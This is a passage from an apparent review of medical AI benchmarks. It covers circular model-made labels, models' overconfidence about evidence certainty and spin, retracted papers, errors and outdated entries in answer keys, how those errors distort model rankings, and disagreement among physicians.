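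The agreement figures have a further weakness, because DeepSeek V3, rather than a person, judged whether each source agreed with the review. Polzak and colleagues gave the model one source at a time and counted the source as agreeing if the model's answer matched the review's label. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, put the average at 2.18 trials per question, and some questions have only one. For those questions, agreement means little more than that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, so the comparison of 92% with 41% partly compares the model with itself.

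Circularity can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek V3 would then have scored close to zero when no source agreed with the review. Some conclusions only appear once the trials are combined. Suppose two trials each find a risk ratio of 0.75, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.02. A model that looks for statistical significance would classify each trial alone as "no difference". Pooling them gives 0.75 with an interval from 0.60 to 0.93, which the reviewers would report as "lower". Neither source "agrees" with the review, and reaching the right answer takes arithmetic rather than scepticism. A source can also fail to agree because DeepSeek V3 misread it, or because the abstract omits the figures the reviewers used, as in the trial of methylphenidate for Parkinson's disease.

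The other 23 models didn't generate the labels, but a paper that one model misreads is probably hard for the rest too. Either human labels or a separate analysis of the questions with several sources would resolve this.

This objection doesn't apply to the trend with certainty, since the reviewers supplied those ratings. But questions with weak evidence are also more likely to have the label "uncertain effect", which models seldom chose, so the two findings are largely the same. And because the annotators had discarded conclusions in which reviewers found a difference but distrusted it, MedEvidence rarely tested whether models would accept a weak positive result. Models in 2025 rarely answered "uncertain effect" when reviewers did, but "lack of scepticism" is only one possible reason.

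Some errors went the other way. All 24 models got a question wrong about whether surgical drains change the rate of lymphocysts, pockets of fluid that can form after an operation. In one trial, patients with drains had more complications, but fewer had free fluid on ultrasound (18%, against 36% without drains). The other trial found no significant difference. DeepSeek V3 called these results conflicting and answered "uncertain effect". The label is "no difference" because the reviewers pooled the trials and found no significant difference.

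Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* that newer models often make this kind of error. Their benchmark has 3,602 questions, each with two to four abstracts. In 780 of them, the abstracts contradict one another and nothing in the text explains why. Reviewers chose the better-supported conclusion as the reference answer, for instance preferring a randomised trial to preliminary work. The eight models were told in the prompt that the evidence conflicted and that they should commit to the better-supported conclusion, but they matched the reference on only 4% to 34% of these questions. In 69% of the failures, the model didn't commit to any main conclusion.

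The two best models were Gemini 3.6 Flash, at 33.9%, and GPT-6.1 Terra, at 19.1%. Both ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning and hedged less than the others. In 42% of Gemini's failures and 29% of GPT's, the model chose a conclusion that one of the abstracts supported but the reviewers had not picked.

The models may not have been wrong. In one sample item, some rat studies report that the hormone ANP stimulates the release of renin and others report that it inhibits it. The reference answer is inhibition, but a careful reader might well decline to choose. Zhang, Ma and colleagues accept that other answers may have partial support. A program proposed the candidate answers. It gave original research a starting weight of 0.65 and reviews 0.62, and added up to 0.02 for a prestigious journal. It didn't consider randomisation or sample size, although the reviewers made the final decisions.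 Only 789 of the 3,602 questions pair a disease with a drug or other chemical, so most of the benchmark isn't about treatments.

The two benchmarks penalise opposite mistakes. On some MedEvidence questions, a model loses the point for giving a definite answer, while on the conflict questions it is penalised for hedging. A benchmark with only one kind of question would reward a model that always hedges or one that always gives a definite answer.

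### Misleading abstracts and retracted papers

A stronger study can still have a misleading abstract. A report has "spin" when it overstates a treatment's benefit, for example by playing down a non-significant main result. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models on 30 pairs of abstracts from an earlier experiment with doctors and researchers. All 30 pairs came from cancer trials whose main outcomes were not significant. One abstract in each pair had spin, and the other was a neutral rewrite that differed in length by at most 25 words.

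The models rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to help patients. Spin had raised human experts' ratings by 0.71 points, and it raised every model's rating by more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly sorted 97% of abstracts into spun and neutral when asked to, but spin still raised its benefit ratings more than the experts'. The spin also carried over into plain-language summaries. Three models that rated the summaries scored the treatment 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the source abstract had been spun.

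This experiment is the closest of these to the paired design above, but it varies presentation rather than study design. The pairs don't isolate wording perfectly. In Yun and colleagues' printed example, the neutral version adds death rates and another non-significant outcome, which gives a reader some legitimate reason to rate the treatment lower. All 22 models are at least two years old.

Even an honestly written abstract may state a finding more confidently than the rest of the paper does. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026), the model GPT-OSS 120B rated the strength of the main claim in different parts of each article. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. This is weak evidence because a language model did the rating. If the result holds up,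 it is a problem for benchmarks such as MedEvidence that supply mostly abstracts, because a model could report its source faithfully and still sound too confident.

Mo and colleagues tested whether models detect evidence that makes no sense. They replaced the treatment in 203 MedEvidence questions and the trial reports with an invented word, an unrelated medicine, an object or a poison. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly answered as if nothing had changed. One interpreted "SIM card" as some kind of flat, absorbable material. Telling the model that it was an experienced clinician and Cochrane reviewer made no difference. A prompt that encouraged scepticism produced more "uncertain" answers, but the average increase over the original questions was below 13 percentage points for every model.

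Mo and colleagues don't argue that a model should always reject such evidence. The question is about what the supplied studies found, and a model scores well on MedEvidence by sticking to them. If a benchmark is meant to test whether models challenge their sources, the models have to be told to do so. The benchmark also has to include believable studies that deserve to be challenged, because a model can doubt a report that mustard gas is good for patients without appraising the trial's methods.

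Retracted papers are a more realistic case. A journal retracts a paper when it no longer stands behind it, often because of error or fraud, but the abstract may stay the same. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026), three open-weight models, working offline from titles and abstracts, wrongly classified 82% to 88% of 161 high-profile retracted articles as not retracted. They produced only 28 false positives among 34,070 sound articles. A human reader without internet access would struggle too, so this mainly tests the models' recall and is weak evidence of how an agent that can look up a paper's status would perform.

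What matters more is whether a system relies on retracted work in its answers. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell articles. It proposes a score for this:

$$R_a = 1 - \frac{\text{retracted papers cited as support without a warning}}{\max(1,\ \text{all papers cited as support})}$$

If an answer cites ten papers as support and doesn't flag that two of them were retracted, it scores 0.8. An answer with no citations scores a perfect 1, so the benchmark also needs a measure that rewards citing sources. Because most papers are never retracted, scores will also be close to 1 unless the builder picks topics where retractions are common.

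### Stating how certain the evidence is

Rating certainty is a separate skill from reaching the right verdict. Wang and Chen asked GPT-5 about 8,533 Cochrane reviews without showing it the abstracts. It gave the right answer on 67.8% of questions but chose the right certainty level, out of five options, on only 38.8%. It was also poor at identifying reviews in which trials and observational studies had disagreed, with an F1 of 0.13.

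These numbers understate what a model can do when it can read the evidence. GPT-5 had to guess at the contents of an abstract it couldn't see, because one of the five certainty options was "missing" and the question about disagreement was about what the abstract reported. GPT-4o wrote the labels, and when Wang and Chen checked 100 of its question-and-answer pairs, 86 were fully consistent with the source.

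The smaller GPT-4o-mini's scores for American Heart Association recommendations put the levels of evidence in roughly the right order but barely separated them. The model gave about 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5 to recommendations backed by several randomised trials or meta-analyses, and 3.6 to 3.8 to those based on limited data or expert opinion. A reader could hardly tell from one score which kind of evidence supported a recommendation.

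In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026), Tayebi Arasteh had open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters rate the evidence behind short claims as high, moderate, low or very low. Their median accuracy was 22%, slightly worse than the 25% expected from random guessing. A simple classifier using the models' internal activations reached 47%. Tayebi Arasteh takes this as a sign that the models contain information about evidence strength that their ratings don't reflect.

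Three features of the benchmark weaken that conclusion:

- About 96% of the graded claims came from single trials, which a program had sorted into bands by an automated risk-of-bias score. The claim itself contains no details of the study, so neither a model nor a doctor could work out the band from it.
- Of the 513 claims with the label "high", 396 describe practices that a later trial overturned. The label records how good the evidence seemed beforehand. A model that knows about the reversal and answers "low" gets no credit.
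- Almost half of the test claims (1,501 of 3,093) have the label "low". Answering "low" every time would score 48.5%, which beats the median classifier.

Other researchers have tested models on the step before the rating, when reviewers judge the risk of bias in each trial. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, used Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool, RoB 2, to build 14,820 queries from 860 trials. Even when models found good evidence in a trial's paper, they drew the wrong conclusion from it in 19% to 40% of cases. Human raters often disagree when using this tool, so some of these errors may be ordinary differences of judgment.

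In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) had two frontier models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, estimate the probability of hypotheses about genes and cells from related experiments. Both models ranked true hypotheses above false ones fairly well, but their estimates were too low and, overall, no more accurate than answering 50% every time. The hypotheses concern cell lines and genetic associations, so the result may not apply to treatments.

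### EvidenceAgentBench

EvidenceAgentBench, which Gumus released in November 2026, scores certainty and wording separately. Its 65 questions come from 50 recent Cochrane reviews. In the open-search condition, an agent can search two literature databases, PubMed and Europe PMC, and read abstracts, including that of the review itself. It then submits the direction of the effect, the estimate, the certainty, the harms and its sources. An AI judge checks each criterion on a rubric, except that a program checks for citations the agent never retrieved:

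| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives the direction of the effect | +3 |
| Gives the estimate with its interval | +2 |
| States the certainty within one GRADE level of the review's | +2 |
| Words the effect to match the review's certainty | +1 |
| Gives a reason why the reviewers lowered the certainty (34 items) | +1 |
| Cites at least two relevant sources that the agent retrieved | +2 |
| Reports the harm, or else a second outcome (61 items) | +1 |
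| Mentions a caveat specific to the item (not yet in use) | +1 |
| Cites a source that the agent never retrieved | −6 |
| Cites an irrelevant source as support | −4 |
| Overclaims, by more than one GRADE level or by calling the effect proven | −3 |
| Recommends a treatment for a specific patient, or strays from the question | −3 |
| Refuses to answer | −2 |

The wording rule is strict. High certainty calls for a plain statement, moderate for "probably" or "likely", low for "may" or "might", and very low for "very uncertain". The score for an answer is

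$$\text{score} = \frac{\max(0,\ P - N)}{P_{\max}}$$

where $P$ is the points earned, $N$ is the points lost to penalties, and $P_{\max}$ is the number of points available on that item.

An item is worth 12 points when every positive criterion except the unused caveat applies. An answer that gets everything right but states a low-certainty effect too plainly earns 11 of 12, or 0.92. If it also cites one paper that the agent never retrieved, it loses 6 more points, leaving 5 of 12, or 0.42. Gumus counts any score below 0.6 as a failure.

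These weights are debatable. An answer that calls low-certainty evidence "high" loses two points for the level, one for the wording and three for overclaiming, six in total. An answer with a typing error in a citation also loses six. Ten answers in the study cited a paper that the agent hadn't retrieved, and eight of those citations were mistyped identifiers of papers it had retrieved.

Four open-weight agents, all running on one laptop, answered each question three times, for 780 runs:

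| Agent | Mean score | Lost the certainty-level points | Lost the wording point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 0.895 | 3% of runs | 19% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 0.888 | 2% | 33% |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.876 | 2% | 24% |
| Ornith 1.5 | 0.839 | 4% | 33% |

The differences in mean score are too small to rank the agents. The main finding is the difference between the last two columns. Agents rarely got the certainty level wrong, but they lost the wording point more often than any other. Of the 202 submitted answers that lost the wording point, 157 (78%) were too strong and 30 were too weak. Agents lost this point most often on low-certainty evidence, in 48% of runs. Agents that had read the review still overstated the effect in 114 of their 639 answers (18%).

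The two criteria use different standards. An answer can be one level off and keep the certainty points, but its wording has to fit the review's exact level. If the review rates the evidence "moderate" and the agent rates it "high" and states the effect plainly, the agent loses the wording point even though its wording matches its own rating. This difference can't explain the overstated answers on low-certainty items, which make up 87 of the 157, because the ratings that earn the certainty points there (very low, low and moderate) all call for a hedge.

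The prompt may be partly responsible for the overstatement. It requires a "bottom line", with options that include "higher", "lower" and "little or no difference", and a separate entry for certainty, but it has no instruction to hedge the bottom line. Nearly half of the overstated answers, counting those from runs with the review blocked, were plain statements of little or no difference, so those agents may have just been using the phrase in the prompt. Running the same agents with an explicit instruction to match wording to certainty would show how much overstatement remains.

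Gumus drafted the rubrics from the reviews' abstracts. Physicians are still reviewing the drafts, and Gumus leaves it to them to decide whether such statements should lose the point. The published scores don't reflect any of their decisions, and no frontier model has been evaluated on the test.

The open-search condition also reveals little about how agents weigh conflicting studies. Agents found the Cochrane review in 83% to 87% of runs, but on average only 4% to 6% of the papers it cites. They mostly reported the reviewers' synthesis rather than making their own, and scores fell sharply when Gumus blocked access to the review. Answers failed 2.3% of the time when the agent had read the latest review, compared with 29.8% when it never retrieved that review. In one failure, Qwen3.8 read a 2020 review whose record mentioned newer ones, didn't look for them, and reported low certainty, whereas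 the current review reports high certainty that there is no difference.

Some evidence suggests that instructions can reduce overconfidence in stronger models. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) compared a standard prompt with one about whether the evidence was sufficient, using Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. With the second prompt, the share of answers that an AI judge rated unsafely overconfident fell from 49.3% to 24.7%, though the size of the drop depended on the judge and some models became less helpful. Most test cases lacked information about the patient rather than good studies, so it is unclear whether the same instruction would make a model write "may reduce" when the trials are weak.

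## Wrong, incomplete and outdated answer keys

A model may lose a point because the answer key is flawed. On the question about heart closure and stroke, DeepSeek V3 lost the point for an answer that fitted Cochrane's result at least as well as the label did. A label error is a flaw in an item that makes the scorer reject a good answer or accept a bad one. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) treats each label as an estimate of the answer a conscientious physician would give. This is useful because researchers can try to measure how often the estimates are wrong.

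### Five kinds of label error

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong key | CliniFact's program labelled some abstracts as reporting a result that they didn't report |
| More than one defensible answer | "No difference" and "uncertain effect" both fit the 2015 result on heart closure, but only one earns the point |
| Missing information | A question asks what a heart tracing shows and doesn't include the tracing |
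| Incomplete list of errors | Annotators mark three false statements in a chatbot's reply and overlook two more, so a model that finds those two gets penalised for false alarms |
| Key that was right when written | Trials published since 2015 favour heart closure, and the label still says "no difference" |

A doctor who rejects an answer key hasn't necessarily found an error, because experts also disagree about sound items. One way to check is to give both sides the same evidence and enough time to read it. If the key is wrong, the argument should end once everyone has seen the source. If information is missing, such as a tracing, the experts will agree that they can't answer, or will agree on the answer once they have it. An annotator who overlooked a false statement will usually accept that it is false when a colleague points it out. With an outdated key, there may be no dispute, because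 two cardiologists can agree about what the trials showed in 2015 and about what they show now.

Items with more than one defensible answer are harder to classify, because experts may still disagree after reading all the evidence. The error is in the item, because it gives credit for only one of those answers.

### Audits of existing keys

Missing information is the easiest flaw to spot. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, includes a physician's notes on questions from four widely used sets. One question asks which blade angle suits a dental cleaning procedure, but its four options are just the letters A, B, C and D, with no text. A MedQA question depends on an electrocardiogram that isn't included. A model marked correct on either question has guessed or has seen the answer before.

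Reviewers who already know the key can overlook missing information in a question because they read it with the answer in mind. To prevent this, Saab, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, had 18 American physicians check MedQA, with at least three per question, and record whether anything was missing before they saw the key. The physicians agreed about 90% of the time on whether a key was wrong, but only 81% of the time on the questions where an audit matters most, those that Google's Med-Gemini model had missed.

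In *FindTheFlaws* (2025), two clinicians judged each of 319 hard MedQA questions, and each agreed with the key only slightly more than half the time. Some of the disagreement may reflect the difficulty of the questions or differences between British and American practice, rather than wrong keys. But the selection method would also have concentrated wrong keys, because 80% of the questions were ones that a version of GPT-4 had missed. If 50 keys in 1,000 are wrong and a model answers 90% of the other 950 questions correctly, it will miss 95 of those and disagree with nearly all of the 50 wrong keys. About a third of its apparent mistakes will then be mistakes in the key.

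Shao, Tang and colleagues (2025) also selected for difficulty in *Medical Agents Bench for Complex Medical Reasoning*, keeping only questions from eight datasets that fewer than half of their models got right. Four medical students reviewed the candidates. If one objected to a question, the group discussed it and removed it if at least two students agreed. They removed 21 questions: five had wrong answers, five lacked clinical context and 11 were clinically irrelevant. Five wrong answers looks like very few for a final benchmark of 862 questions chosen in this way. Students may hesitate to overrule a published key, and the two-vote rule leaves in any error that only one of them recognises.

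Builders can also introduce errors when they rewrite questions. For MedXpertQA, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rephrased exam questions and added more wrong options, and licensed doctors then reviewed all 4,683 results. Zuo and colleagues list 528 problems in the text questions and 440 in those with images. By far the largest group, 399, were options that didn't apply to the question. The reviewers corrected most of the faulty questions and deleted 223. These problems were found in drafts, so the counts reflect errors that rewriting introduced, not errors that remain. No category specifically covers wrong answer keys.

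The effect of label errors on a benchmark also depends on which part of the label is wrong. For *MedErrBench*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned exam questions into clinical notes, some with a deliberate mistake, and had two clinicians check every note. In the English test set, 7.5% of items had the wrong label, but about 60% of those labels confused two categories of mistake, "management" and "treatment". That confusion wouldn't affect the score of a model that only had to say whether a note contained a mistake. About 12% of the Arabic notes had more serious problems, including outdated procedures and clinically inappropriate corrections.

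*MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) built similar notes for a benchmark that tests whether agents can find every relevant document in a large collection. A script converted exam questions into 7,876 notes by inserting one of the answer options as a statement. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then checked whether each inserted sentence answered the original question. It rewrote 495 notes and dropped 545, about 13% in total. The check covered only whether the note made sense as an answer, so a wrong key in the original exam would have passed.

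Their next step matters more for intervention claims. They removed another 2,731 notes because the answer was a drug, treatment or management decision, and they considered such questions more open-ended than questions about diagnoses, causes or organisms. For the same reason, they discarded 966 of the 1,497 notes they had taken from MEDEC, an earlier error-detection benchmark. Excluding these notes is sensible for a test of search, but a benchmark about treatments has to include treatment questions, even when they have several defensible answers.

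The highest error rate comes from MedCalc-Bench, which asks models to calculate medical risk scores from a patient's notes. To produce the original labels, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts from each note and a program calculated the score. Ye and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro five times on each of the 1,047 test items, with a search tool and a code interpreter but without the original label, and accepted a new label if at least four runs agreed. They estimate that at least 27% of the original labels were wrong or impossible to calculate.

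Three physicians then calculated 50 of the scores, with one physician per item. Their answers matched the new label in 37 cases, the original in 10 and neither in three. The 50 came from the items on which the two sets of labels differed most, so the 80% error rate among these original labels can't be applied to the whole key. Even so, a risk score follows a published formula, so it should be easier to label than a verdict on a treatment.

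The measured accuracy of leading models was 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the corrected labels, though part of this may come from a new rule that gives credit for declining to answer when the notes lack the necessary facts. The errors also affected training. On the items that physicians had labelled, a model that Ye and colleagues trained on the new labels beat one trained on the originals by 13.5 points.

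### Errors that nobody marked

Some benchmarks test whether a system can find the false statements in a chatbot's answer. The answer key lists the errors that annotators found, and everything else counts as correct. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) investigated how complete such a list is.

Researchers collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections, including 140 from a model told to insert an error, and split them at line breaks into 4,377 sections. Eight medical experts, six students in medical training and six AI researchers did the first pass of annotation. At least two annotators reviewed each of 1,741 sections that contained a claim. They disagreed about 402 sections and agreed about the other 1,339, but they agreed that there was an error in only six.

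GPT-5 then looked for errors in the same material. Cecil and Freedman pooled the sections on which annotators had disagreed with one another or with GPT-5, and added 35 from answers with a planted error that nobody had found, for a total of 834. At least one general practitioner and one fact-checker judged each section. The fact-checkers were recruited from an online platform that tests fact-checking skills. Each reviewer gave a first verdict, read the earlier reviewers' comments, and could then report an error they had missed. The doctors found errors in 692 sections (83%) and the fact-checkers in 596 (71%).

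Cecil and Freedman used these rulings to build new keys and scored GPT-5 and the individual annotators against them. In the table, false alarms lower precision and missed errors lower recall.

| Key | Reader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' unanimous verdicts | GPT-5 | 2% | 83% |
| The same, plus doctors' rulings | GPT-5 | 90% | 71% |
| The same, plus doctors' rulings | One annotator | 87% | 21% |
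| Unanimous verdicts, plus fact-checkers' rulings | GPT-5 | 90% | 80% |
| Unanimous verdicts, plus fact-checkers' rulings | One annotator | 75% | 20% |

A single annotator found about a fifth of the errors, and a key that misses errors counts correct flags as false alarms. In the first two rows, almost all of GPT-5's flags count as false alarms when scored against the annotators' key, but nine in ten are correct when scored against the doctors' key. A developer who relied on the annotators' key would reject the detector.

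When annotators each miss most of the errors, majority voting makes the answer key even less complete. If three annotators each find 20% of the errors independently, a majority vote would include only about 10% of them, half as many as one annotator would find alone.

The 20% figure probably exaggerates how careless the annotators were, because the doctors who adjudicated used a broader definition of error. The annotators were told they didn't need to check references, while the doctors were given a non-existent publication as an example of a minor error. Citations came up in the comments on 21% of the sections that doctors judged wrong. The comments may also have swayed the doctors, who found errors in 65% of sections at first and in another 20% after reading the comments. But 65% is still a large share of sections on which at least one earlier reader had either missed an error or seen one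 that wasn't there.

The comparison also favours GPT-5, because its flags helped to decide which sections the adjudicators saw. When Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 again and scored the new flags against the same keys, recall fell to 67% and 74%. Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose flags had not been used to choose the sections, reached 59% and 65%. Both models' recall was still far higher than a single annotator's.

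Medical training didn't seem to help the annotators. Judged against the doctors' key, the medical experts found 12% of the errors, the students 22% and the AI researchers 37%. The comparison is rough because the groups read different sections. A plausible explanation is that the students and researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, while the experts could rely on what they knew.

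Experts may also have missed errors in MedExpert, an older dataset of chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health in which they marked the sentences with errors. Cecil and Freedman gave doctors 124 sections where GPT-5 disagreed with the published annotations. In 65 of these, GPT-5 had flagged an error that MedExpert didn't list, and the doctors confirmed 51 (78%). Some of the confirmed errors were trivial, such as one about whether doctors use stirrups during amniocentesis (a test of the fluid around a fetus), but others could do harm, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal afterwards.

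In the other 59 sections, MedExpert listed an error that GPT-5 hadn't flagged, and the doctors upheld only 32 of these. A key can therefore contain false entries as well as gaps. Cecil and Freedman warn that their definition of an error is broader than MedExpert's, so the review doesn't test MedExpert against its own definition. The doctors also saw only disputed sections, so the 78% can't be used to estimate how many errors remain in the sections that GPT-5 and MedExpert both passed.

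### Keys that go out of date

A label can become wrong without anyone having made a mistake. Gumus could compare a Cochrane review with its earlier version for 29 questions in EvidenceAgentBench, and the conclusion had changed for 11 of them (38%). With so few questions, the 95% interval is wide, from about 23% to 56%.

A benchmark built from the old versions would now penalise up-to-date answers on those 11 questions. On the 18 whose conclusion stayed the same, it couldn't distinguish a model that had found the current review from one that had memorised the old one. All four of Gumus's agents scored 0.03 to 0.15 higher on these 18 than on questions with no earlier version, as one would expect if they sometimes relied on older reviews.

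Outdated evidence was also the main reason agents failed when they were free to search. In 17 of 20 sampled failures, the agent missed the current review and relied on earlier or other sources. Claude Opus 5.5 classified the failures, and Gumus checked some of its work. Some of those answers would have received full marks under an outdated key.

How quickly a label becomes outdated depends on what the question asks. MedEvidence supplies the trials, so its labels describe what a fixed set of papers shows, which new trials can't change. "Does closing the hole prevent strokes?", with no papers attached, asks about current knowledge and needs a new label whenever the evidence changes. Builders can keep a label from becoming outdated by putting a date in the question, for instance by asking what trials published before 2015 had shown. They should use the date the reviewers last searched for trials,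 which may be many months before the review was published. EvidenceAgentBench stores both the search date and the publication date.

### What wrong keys do to rankings

Wrong keys do most harm near the top of the scale. Suppose 7% of the keys in a multiple-choice benchmark are wrong. A perfect model disagrees with all of them and scores 93%. A model that memorised the key scores 100%. More generally, if $e$ is the share of wrong keys, $a$ is a model's accuracy on the sound items, and $m$ is how often it gives the key's answer on the others, its score is

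$$S = a(1-e) + me$$

Suppose 7% of a benchmark's keys are wrong. A model that gets 98% of the sound items right and never repeats a wrong key scores 0.98 × 0.93, or 91.1%. A second model that gets only 95% of the sound items right but repeats half the wrong keys scores 0.95 × 0.93 + 0.5 × 0.07, or 91.9%, and ranks above the better model. The second model could repeat those errors without having seen the benchmark, because it may have learned from the same outdated textbook as the person who wrote the key, or make the same misreadings as the model that produced the labels.

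GPT-6.1 Sol matched the answer key on 1,233 of MedQA's 1,273 questions. If the key were wrong on 7% of them, or 89 questions, the model could have matched it on at most 1,184 others. It must then have given the same wrong answer as the key on at least 49 of the 89. Either the key is wrong on fewer than 7% of the questions, or the model makes the same mistakes as the key remarkably often. The score alone doesn't show which, so a difference of one or two points at this level shouldn't settle which model knows more medicine.

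The 93% ceiling holds only if every flawed item has a wrong key. On an item with two defensible answers, a perfect model that picks one at random will match the key half the time. If 3% of items had wrong keys and another 4% had two good answers, its expected score would be 95%. Readers therefore can't calculate the ceiling from an audit that reports only a single percentage of "flawed" questions.

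### Repairing a key

The standard remedy is to have two people label every item. Zhang and colleagues applied it after the fact to Evidence Inference, a dataset in which doctors recorded whether a treatment in a randomised trial raised an outcome, lowered it or made no significant difference. They dropped 1,640 of the 12,578 comparisons because only one doctor had annotated them. Double annotation works well when each item has one question to answer, because a careless answer will usually disagree with a careful one. It works much less well when annotators have to list errors. Two annotators who each find 20% of the errors will together find about 36%, and it would take 11 to pass 90%. Even those figures assume that annotators miss errors independently, but in practice everyone tends to miss the subtle ones. Cecil and Freedman's approach of gathering candidate errors from several people and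 at least one model, then having someone else rule on each, is better for such lists.

Language models make re-checking an answer key much less work, because doctors need to look only at the items where a model disagrees with the key. Ye and colleagues chose their 50 items this way. But re-checking only those items biases the correction in favour of the model that flagged them.

Reviewing only the items where a model disagrees with the answer key can inflate that model's score. In a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 items, 70 have wrong keys. A model correctly answers 880 of the 930 items with correct keys. On the other 70, it gives the true answer 50 times and the same wrong answer as the key 20 times. Its true accuracy is 93%, but it scores 90% against the original key. Doctors then review the 100 items where the model and the key disagree, and they correct 50 keys without making any mistakes.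 The model's score rises to 95%, which is too high because the 20 items where it shares the key's error were not reviewed. Another model that answers those 20 items correctly would still be marked wrong on them.

The corrected key has 20 wrong labels instead of the original 70, but the remaining errors all favour one model and perhaps related models. Builders can limit this problem by using flagging models from several companies. They should also have doctors check a random sample of the items on which the models and the key agree. In this example, a sample of 200 from the 900 agreed items would contain four or five wrong labels, enough to detect the problem and estimate its size. None of the audits above reports such a sample.

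Reviewers who have seen the answer from the key or the model may be swayed towards that answer. In Ye and colleagues' study, the physicians saw neither answer for most items and calculated the score from the patient's notes. Cecil and Freedman's adjudicators saw the earlier comments, and 8% of the doctors' judgments then changed from "no error" to "error". Some of those changes were surely improvements, since the comments contained facts that the doctors had forgotten or never known. Recording the verdict before and after the comments are shown, as Cecil and Freedman did, at least lets readers see how much the comments affect it.

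Corrections help other researchers only if the benchmark's builders publish them. Evidence Inference kept a public list of comparisons considered incorrect, questionable or malformed, so Zhang and colleagues could remove 87 of them without repeating the work. MedCalc-Bench has begun to release corrected versions, 1.1 and 1.2, but Ye and colleagues had finished auditing version 1.0 before those came out. Published scores also usually come from version 1.0, including those Anthropic reported when it launched Claude for Healthcare. Scores from different versions aren't comparable, so anyone who cites one needs to give the version number.

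## When experts disagree about the right answer

Correcting an answer key works when experts would agree on the answer after seeing the source, but on many treatment questions they would still disagree. Marking answers to these questions right or wrong means counting one group of competent doctors as correct and another as mistaken. Whether a benchmark should do that depends on why the doctors disagree.

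### Four reasons for disagreement

As Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, point out, a label depends on the annotator, the item and the moment of annotation. For claims about treatments, it helps to divide the differences between annotators into those over evidence and those over values, which makes four sources:

- Missing information. Someone asks whether to take aspirin every day to prevent a heart attack. One doctor pictures a patient who has already had one, and another pictures a healthy 75-year-old with a stomach ulcer. They would probably agree if the question gave the patient's history.
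- Different readings of the evidence. Most early trials of thrombectomy, in which doctors pull a clot out of a brain artery after a stroke, excluded people over 80. Asked about an 84-year-old, one neurologist assumes the benefit carries over and another doesn't.
- Different values or tolerance of risk. Two cardiologists accept that closing a hole in the heart prevents strokes and causes some atrial fibrillation. One thinks the exchange worthwhile for a patient at low risk of stroke, and the other doesn't.
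- Inconsistency within one rater. A neurologist recommends thrombectomy for a patient in March, sees the same scans in April and decides against it.

Experts often disagree about whether a patient needs a procedure, and some reverse their own decisions when asked again. In *Measuring clinical uncertainty and equipoise by applying the agreement study methodology*, Fahed, Darsaut and colleagues (2020) describe an experiment in which 86 neurologists and neuroradiologists at French stroke centres decided whether each of 41 patients should have a thrombectomy. About a third of the patients resembled those in the successful trials, a third fell in a grey zone and a third seemed unsuitable. One doctor chose the procedure for 30% of the patients and another for 98%. Twenty of the doctors answered twice, and for 7 of the 41 patients, at least 5 of them reversed their decision. In *A computed tomography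 based survey study* of pelvic fractures, raters decided three times whether the same patients needed surgery. Their self-agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.58 for experienced raters and 0.51 for inexperienced ones.

It can also be hard to separate questions of evidence from questions of values. Fahed and colleagues recall a decision aid that asked women to weigh the heart protection of menopausal hormone therapy against its risk of breast cancer. Trials later showed that the therapy raised the risk of both heart disease and breast cancer, so there was no trade-off. They conclude that trying to explain disagreement is usually misguided, because doctors disagree when nobody has run the trials that would show which option is better. That may be right for thrombectomy in the grey zone, but it is too sweeping for a benchmark, because its builders can supply a missing fact about the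 patient without waiting for a trial.

### What physicians disagreed about in HealthBench

The largest study of such disagreement, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), analysed 60,896 HealthBench judgments by 186 physicians. Each judgment records whether a chatbot's reply met a criterion. The judgments cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply in one conversation with one of 34 criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. The conversations cover health in general, so only some concern treatments.

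Experts fairly typically agree on roughly 70% to 85% of judgments. Two physicians agreed on 75.6% of criteria in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench. Experts agreed on 69% to 78% of verdicts in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026). Experts judging whether short answers were correct agreed about 84% of the time in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026).

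Borgohain and Mariathas modeled each verdict as the sum of the average pass rate, an adjustment for how lenient the physician is, an adjustment for how easy the criterion is to meet, and a remainder. They then estimated how much each adjustment varies to find where the variation in verdicts comes from.

| Part | Share of variance in verdicts | Typical size (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
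| Physician | 2.4% | 7 percentage points |
| Criterion | 15.8% | 17 percentage points |
| Left over | 81.8% | 38 percentage points |

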